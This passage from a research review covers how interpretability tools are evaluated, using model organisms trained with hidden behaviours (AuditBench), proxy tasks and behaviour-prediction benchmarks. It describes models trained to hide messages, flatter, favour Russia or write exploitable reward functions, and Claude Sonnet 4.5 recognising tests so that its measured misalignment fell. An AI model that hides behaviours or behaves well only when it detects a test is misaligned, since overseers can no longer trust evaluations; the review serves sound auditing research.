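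Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain the results. Changing the order of the data made little difference, though the researchers tested this only on the cake models, most of which were hard to read. The differences between training methods depend on having the earlier model for comparison. For Italian food, oracles that saw only the trained model's activations did about equally well on all versions. All of these models are small and have harmless habits, so the results could differ for larger models with more serious habits.

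### Do the models have their documented behaviours?

Szablewski and colleagues measured how often their models showed each habit. Without that check, an evaluator knows only what the training was supposed to produce. Another 2026 study applied a strict version of the check to some of the AuditBench models.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test a new auditing method. They train a small share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a behaviour and measure how easily the model learns it. A model that already shows the behaviour in some hidden context should learn it more easily than one that doesn't.

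To check that the models showed their hidden behaviours, the researchers first screened 13 AuditBench models against two preregistered criteria. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than 50% of the time, and more often than the original model by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. The six that failed had been trained to flatter users, defer to their mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russia, hide messages in synthetic data and write reward functions that an AI could exploit.

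There is good reason to treat the label on a model organism as a hypothesis about its behaviour, because the training may not have worked as intended. If a model seldom shows its documented behaviour, an investigator who fails to name it may have made no mistake, but a benchmark will count the result against the tool even though the training was at fault. InterpBench had the same problem when a component of a planted circuit turned out to have no effect on the output.

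Kane and colleagues tested only the AuditBench models that were based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and combined transcripts with KTO, so their results do not show that nearly half of AuditBench is defective. AuditBench's published comparison of tools used the Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests.

The criteria also suit some behaviours better than others. AuditBench describes the loyalty to Russia and the self-promotion as subtle, so a model could have learned either one and still show it in fewer than half of its answers. A model could also fail because the original Qwen already behaves similarly. AuditBench's flattery model is supposed to flatter users in a "sensible and appropriate way", but Kane and colleagues looked for unwarranted praise of poor work. A failed screening therefore means that the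 behaviour was not frequent and distinctive enough for their purpose, but the model may still have the behaviour.

The new method separated all seven remaining models from the original Qwen, even though the training examples were merely related to each hidden behaviour. The screening makes this result easier to interpret but limits it to models with fairly obvious behaviours. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

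### Should success on tasks be the standard?

Despite these difficulties, auditing games measure something that people want from interpretability. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal, argued that the whole field should measure its progress in this way. The team proposed that researchers choose a real goal, such as detecting a model that is scheming against its developers, and then find a proxy task for it. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal, and it is suitable only if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

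The team's best argument for testing methods on tasks is its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a better score would make possible. The team learned more from tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. It then cut back its work on SAEs, a decision it thinks it could not have made with confidence from reconstruction scores.

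A task can also show that a partial explanation is enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of the mechanism to find that the tests had stopped working. On this view, researchers should try the simplest method first, such as asking the model, and use a more complicated one only if it does better.

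The main objection is that a proxy can stop tracking the real goal, especially once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team accepts this, citing a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions and so could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team recommends continually looking for flaws in the proxy and replacing it when it no longer tracks the goal. This assumes that researchers would notice, but the real goal usually concerns future models, so nobody can check whether success on the proxy still correlates with success on the goal.

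Full audits were too expensive for tuning the tools in AuditBench, so Sheshadri and colleagues measured whether a tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour. They could check this proxy against full audits, and several tools that did well on it failed to help the agent. The Model Organism Lottery suggests how a similar failure could go unnoticed. A team that improved its oracles on post-hoc models might think it was getting better at finding hidden habits when it was getting better at recognising unnatural training data, because its benchmark scores would rise in either case.

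Other critics worry that if the field drops every idea without a measurable payoff, it might never reach the kind of understanding that would let researchers recognise a bad proxy. They argue that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It recommends that such work have a time limit and end with a concrete test.

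The objection about drifting proxies is correct, but it applies at least as much to the alternatives. Reconstruction error and faithfulness are also proxies, and their connection to any practical goal is less clear than that of an auditing game. The objection is a better argument against relying on one proxy than against using proxies at all. The DeepMind team is wary of model organisms because they may have odd features that real models lack. Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. both recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. Benchmark designers could also keep some training methods secret from tool developers. If a tool developed on transcript-trained models also found the hidden behaviours of integrated and distilled models, it would be much less likely to depend on traces of one kind of training.

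## Predicting the behaviour of naturally trained models on new inputs

Evaluators can also use a naturally trained model, which avoids the traces left by deliberately training in a known mechanism. They use an explanation of the model to predict what it will do on new inputs, then run it on those inputs. They don't need to know the true mechanism, because the model's outputs show whether each prediction was right.

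Researchers have to settle on an explanation before they see the new outputs, since otherwise they could adjust it to fit. They should choose inputs on which rival explanations disagree, and compare the result with that of a black-box baseline, because a model's behaviour is often easy to guess from its earlier answers. Predictions should be probabilities, so that the score can take confidence into account. The usual score, AUROC, depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. Anyone who wants to rely on "90% likely" must therefore also check that such events happen about 90% of the time.

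In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed scoring explanations by whether they help an observer predict a model's answers to altered questions. Later studies mostly used hints that the researchers had put into the prompt.

### Models that agree on the training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. In the training data, the true strings were properly nested, like "(())", and the false ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, like "(()". A model could get every training example right by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The two rules disagree on strings like "())(", which has two of each kind but closes a parenthesis that was never opened.

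The models differed in depth, number of heads, training settings and random seed, but all were at least 99% accurate on new strings like those in their training data. On 1,000 strings where the counting and nesting rules give different answers, 66 models always followed the counting rule and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 judged each string by its first symbol, a shortcut they did not use on strings like the training ones. The rest were less consistent.

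Li and colleagues used only a model's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. In some models, a head's attention from the final token, where the model gives its answer, clearly separates violations from other positions. If a head did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings, they called the head hierarchical and predicted that the model would follow the nesting rule.

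Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the badly nested strings. Such heads were present in 68% of the models that did so. Li and colleagues also measured AUROC on models that they had not used to fit the predictors:

| Predictor | Test models with familiar training settings | Test models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
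| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A baseline that used only three facts about a model's training and architecture beat both predictors that used the model's internals when the test models' settings had appeared in the fitting data. This is partly because models with one layer never learned the nesting rule, so depth alone is enough to predict a third of the cases. When the test models had a combination of depth and weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small) that was absent from the fitting data, the baseline fell almost to chance, while the attention patterns remained informative.

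A second experiment avoids this problem because its 79 models, which turn statements into questions, differ essentially only in their random seeds. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the grammar moves "does" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't". The training sentences fit both rules. The presence of a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted that a model would follow the grammatical rule, with an AUROC of 0.76.

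### A pattern that predicts a rule without causing it

If the hierarchical heads implemented the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should make the models follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this with an ablation that made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with heads that always favour violations did become worse at rejecting badly nested strings. But most hierarchical heads are sign-matching heads, which favour violations only when the last position is itself a violation. Having these heads also predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, yet the ablation made such models follow it more. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result.

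This conflict is less direct than it seems. Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings for the ablation result, but used behaviour on familiar strings for their main predictions. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. When the researchers sorted heads on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule, as a simple causal account would predict. Heads sorted on new strings also predict the rule well, so the predictive and ablation evidence do disagree, but less clearly for heads sorted on familiar strings, the predictor that matters most in practice.

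In the question models, the presence of the head predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablating the head changed the model's use of the grammatical rule by less than one percentage point on average. The likely explanation is that something in training leads a model both to follow the grammar and to develop this attention pattern, even if the model doesn't use the pattern. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where studies have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers, although hair colour itself doesn't affect that response.

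It is also possible that the head matters but other components make up for its loss. In the parenthesis models, ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on new ones. Someone who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

### Predicting errors from causal variables

A pattern can predict a model's behaviour without causing it, but causes may be better predictors on average. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks: IOI, the RAVEL questions, judging whether a price lies between two limits (PriceTag), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and a test of following instructions (UnlearnHP).

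For each task, they first used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores a variable that it needs for the answer. They then built two predictors:

- Counterfactual simulation records the variable's value on a new input and inserts it while the model processes familiar inputs that it normally gets right. The score is the share of these runs that give the output the hypothesised algorithm predicts.
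- Value probing trains a linear classifier to recognise the variable's possible values on familiar inputs. If the classifier is unsure which value a new input has, the method predicts an error.

In IOI, for example, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the answer to a new sentence is the second name. The researchers insert the variable from that sentence into ten familiar ones. If the model then outputs the second name in nine of them, the score is 0.9, which suggests that it handled the new sentence in its usual way. If it outputs the second name in only four, it probably handled the new sentence differently, and its answer to that sentence is more likely to be wrong.

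The baselines for the causal methods were the model's confidence in its answer and correctness probes, which are classifiers trained on activations from right and wrong answers. On familiar kinds of input, the causal methods had no consistent advantage. A probe at the last token of the prompt beat counterfactual simulation on PriceTag (0.955 against 0.907) and UnlearnHP (0.940 against 0.919), and confidence beat counterfactual simulation on MMLU.

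The researchers then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the task but made the model less accurate. The table gives AUROC for one such change per task. The confidence figures are for the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe at last token | Probe at causal variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, another currency | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
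| IOI, names from another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| RAVEL, other examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes that Huang and colleagues tried, and they report that it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Comparing the last two columns is the most direct test of whether knowing the causal location helps, because both use the same kind of probe in different places. The location made a large difference on IOI, a smaller one on PriceTag and RAVEL, and almost none on the other two tasks. Counterfactual simulation's lead must therefore come partly from the extra runs, which confidence scores don't require.

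The method's near-perfect score on IOI may be less impressive than it looks. The method lets researchers infer which name the variable should point to from either the new sentence or the model's answer. If they infer it from the sentence, they already know the right answer and could check the model's answer against it directly. The baselines also omit an obvious black-box alternative, a second language model that reads the question and judges the answer.

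Huang and colleagues found that locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted errors better, but this relationship disappeared when IIA was close to 1. Some early-layer representations had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes on to make a mistake, as a person can read a sum correctly and still add it up wrongly. A location can therefore score high on either measure and low on the other. When two locations have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the one that predicts errors better.

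### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

In these experiments, the researchers knew the task and had a good idea of what the model should compute. In the Anthropic study *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance. No interpretability tool they tested beat a baseline given only the transcript.

Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, works as follows:

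1. The target model answers 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model uses to count how often the behaviour occurs.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find out what drives the behaviour. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times.
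4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B described the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference. Gemma had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of the arithmetic.

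The pipeline turns such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues kept true claims only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and false claims only if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent had selected each edit as worth testing. The labels come from running the edited prompts, so they don't depend on whether the agent's explanation is right. The researchers removed claims with vague causes, results that did not replicate, or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

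A predictor agent then read the original conversation and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. It could also call one tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, SAEs, and a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe a single activation in words. The AUROC for three different predictors was:

| Information given to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
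|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same on Qwen3-8B, with or without visible reasoning, and on the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings.

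The predictors did use the tools' output. In one example, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25. Gemma's recommendation indeed stayed the same after the edit.

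In another example, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from a default value elsewhere in the prompt. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc because it was famous, and that changing the default would have no effect.

The tools tended to make Opus answer more often that an edit wouldn't matter. With the autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

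One reason may be that the tools describe what is present in an activation but not what it causes. Only 3 of the 479 true claims had autoencoder descriptions explicitly stating that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to the predictions from the transcript raised AUROC by only 0.001.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test tools that change activations or edits made by the predictor itself, because these would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast. The result therefore provides little evidence about causal methods. It is also unclear how much any tool could have improved on the baseline, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

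### Do planted models rank the tools in the same way?

The results on natural behaviours don't give a clear ranking to compare with. With Opus as the predictor, the three tools are within 0.004 of one another, far too close to say which is best. With Gemini, activation oracles come first, but only because they worsen its predictions the least.

It is easier to compare whether a tool helps at all. SAEs made no difference in Pando, which matches the results on natural behaviours. But in AuditBench, SAEs and activation oracles helped the investigator identify some planted habits, especially in models trained on documents. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to traces of narrow training, which an auditor can spot because they seem out of place in the conversation. In the randomNum example, the cause was two ordinary words in the prompt, so there was no such anomaly to find.

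This explanation is plausible, but planting isn't the only difference. Auditors in AuditBench had to discover an unknown habit, while the predictors here knew the behaviour and had to judge one possible cause. A tool might help people decide where to look without helping them judge causes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run the same edit-prediction test on models with planted habits. If the tools helped there, planting would be the likely reason for their success in AuditBench. Relevance patching, the best tool in Pando, would also be worth testing on natural behaviours, since it estimates which parts of the input affect the answer.

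Karvonen and colleagues doubt that tools are needed to suggest causes. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. In every case, the known cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers.

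### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues' *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) announces a competition that applies the same idea to difficult mathematics. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as rewording the problem, renaming its variables or adding irrelevant information. They must predict whether the model would still solve the changed problem. A model counts as not robust if it fails on most of the changed versions. The score is the share of cases an entrant classifies correctly.

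Small changes to a problem's text can lower even a strong model's success rate. On one geometry problem, rewording reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%. On another problem, typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%.

The organisers tried two baselines on a sample of the data, where guessing would score 50%. A probe on the model's activations scored 58%, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its reasoning scored 69%, with a spread of about 10 points. The rules allow entrants to use black-box statistics as well as activations, so the winner may not need to explain the model's mechanism. A useful additional baseline would use only the model's name and the type of change. Every type of model in the test also appears in the public data, so an entrant could do well just by learning which models are fragile, much as depth and weight decay predicted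 the rules in the parenthesis experiment.

The planned test set has 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. If these cases were independent, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The true margin is probably larger because several cases share each problem. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

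### What a successful prediction leaves open

The sign-matching heads show why some researchers don't accept prediction as a test of understanding. Someone who took these heads for the mechanism behind the nesting rule, and removed their attention patterns to stop a model from following it, would have made the model follow the rule more strongly. Li and colleagues reply that they have a different aim. An engineer can benefit from knowing the conditions in which an instrument fails without knowing every detail of how it works, and a reliable warning sign in a model would be valuable for the same reason.

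This is a good argument for using correlates as warnings, but not for using them to repair a model. Even a warning is reliable only while the correlation holds. The hierarchical heads' AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were new, even though the models were still tiny transformers doing the same task. Researchers who know why a correlate predicts a behaviour can better judge when it will stop doing so.

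A predictor can also succeed without help from the explanation. Comparing against a baseline without the tool controls for this, as it does for the elicitation confounder, but the tool's measured benefit depends on who is predicting. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Evaluators should therefore measure a tool's benefit with several predictors, including the strongest available.

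In their other training experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own answers, and it became about as good at this as Opus reading the transcript. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, so Qwen's accuracy does not show that it had learned to consult its own internal state.

Rare behaviour is a harder problem. CHIVE includes only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of answers to a prompt, and its true claims require a change of at least 50 points. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. Balanced test sets can also make predictors look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a predictor catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If half of the answers are wrong, 80% of its warnings are correct. If only 4% are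 wrong, as in one of Huang and colleagues' altered tasks, about one warning in seven is correct.

Researchers can partly make up for this by searching for rare behaviour instead of waiting for it. Karvonen and colleagues note that their screening step could look for a particular kind of behaviour, such as flattery. They also ran the pipeline on conversations in which an automated auditor deliberately put the model in risky situations. Targeted searches make a behaviour easier to find if someone knows roughly what might trigger it, but they help much less with triggers nobody has thought of.

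Finally, anyone who can run an edited prompt doesn't need to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and defend their test as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised that it was being tested. They argue that a tool's failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for its use on harder ones. Such a failure is a reason to distrust the tool's explanation of why a model did something, but it is weaker evidence against using the tool only to detect a state such as test recognition. A tool could detect that state reliably without helping to predict which edits would change the behaviour.
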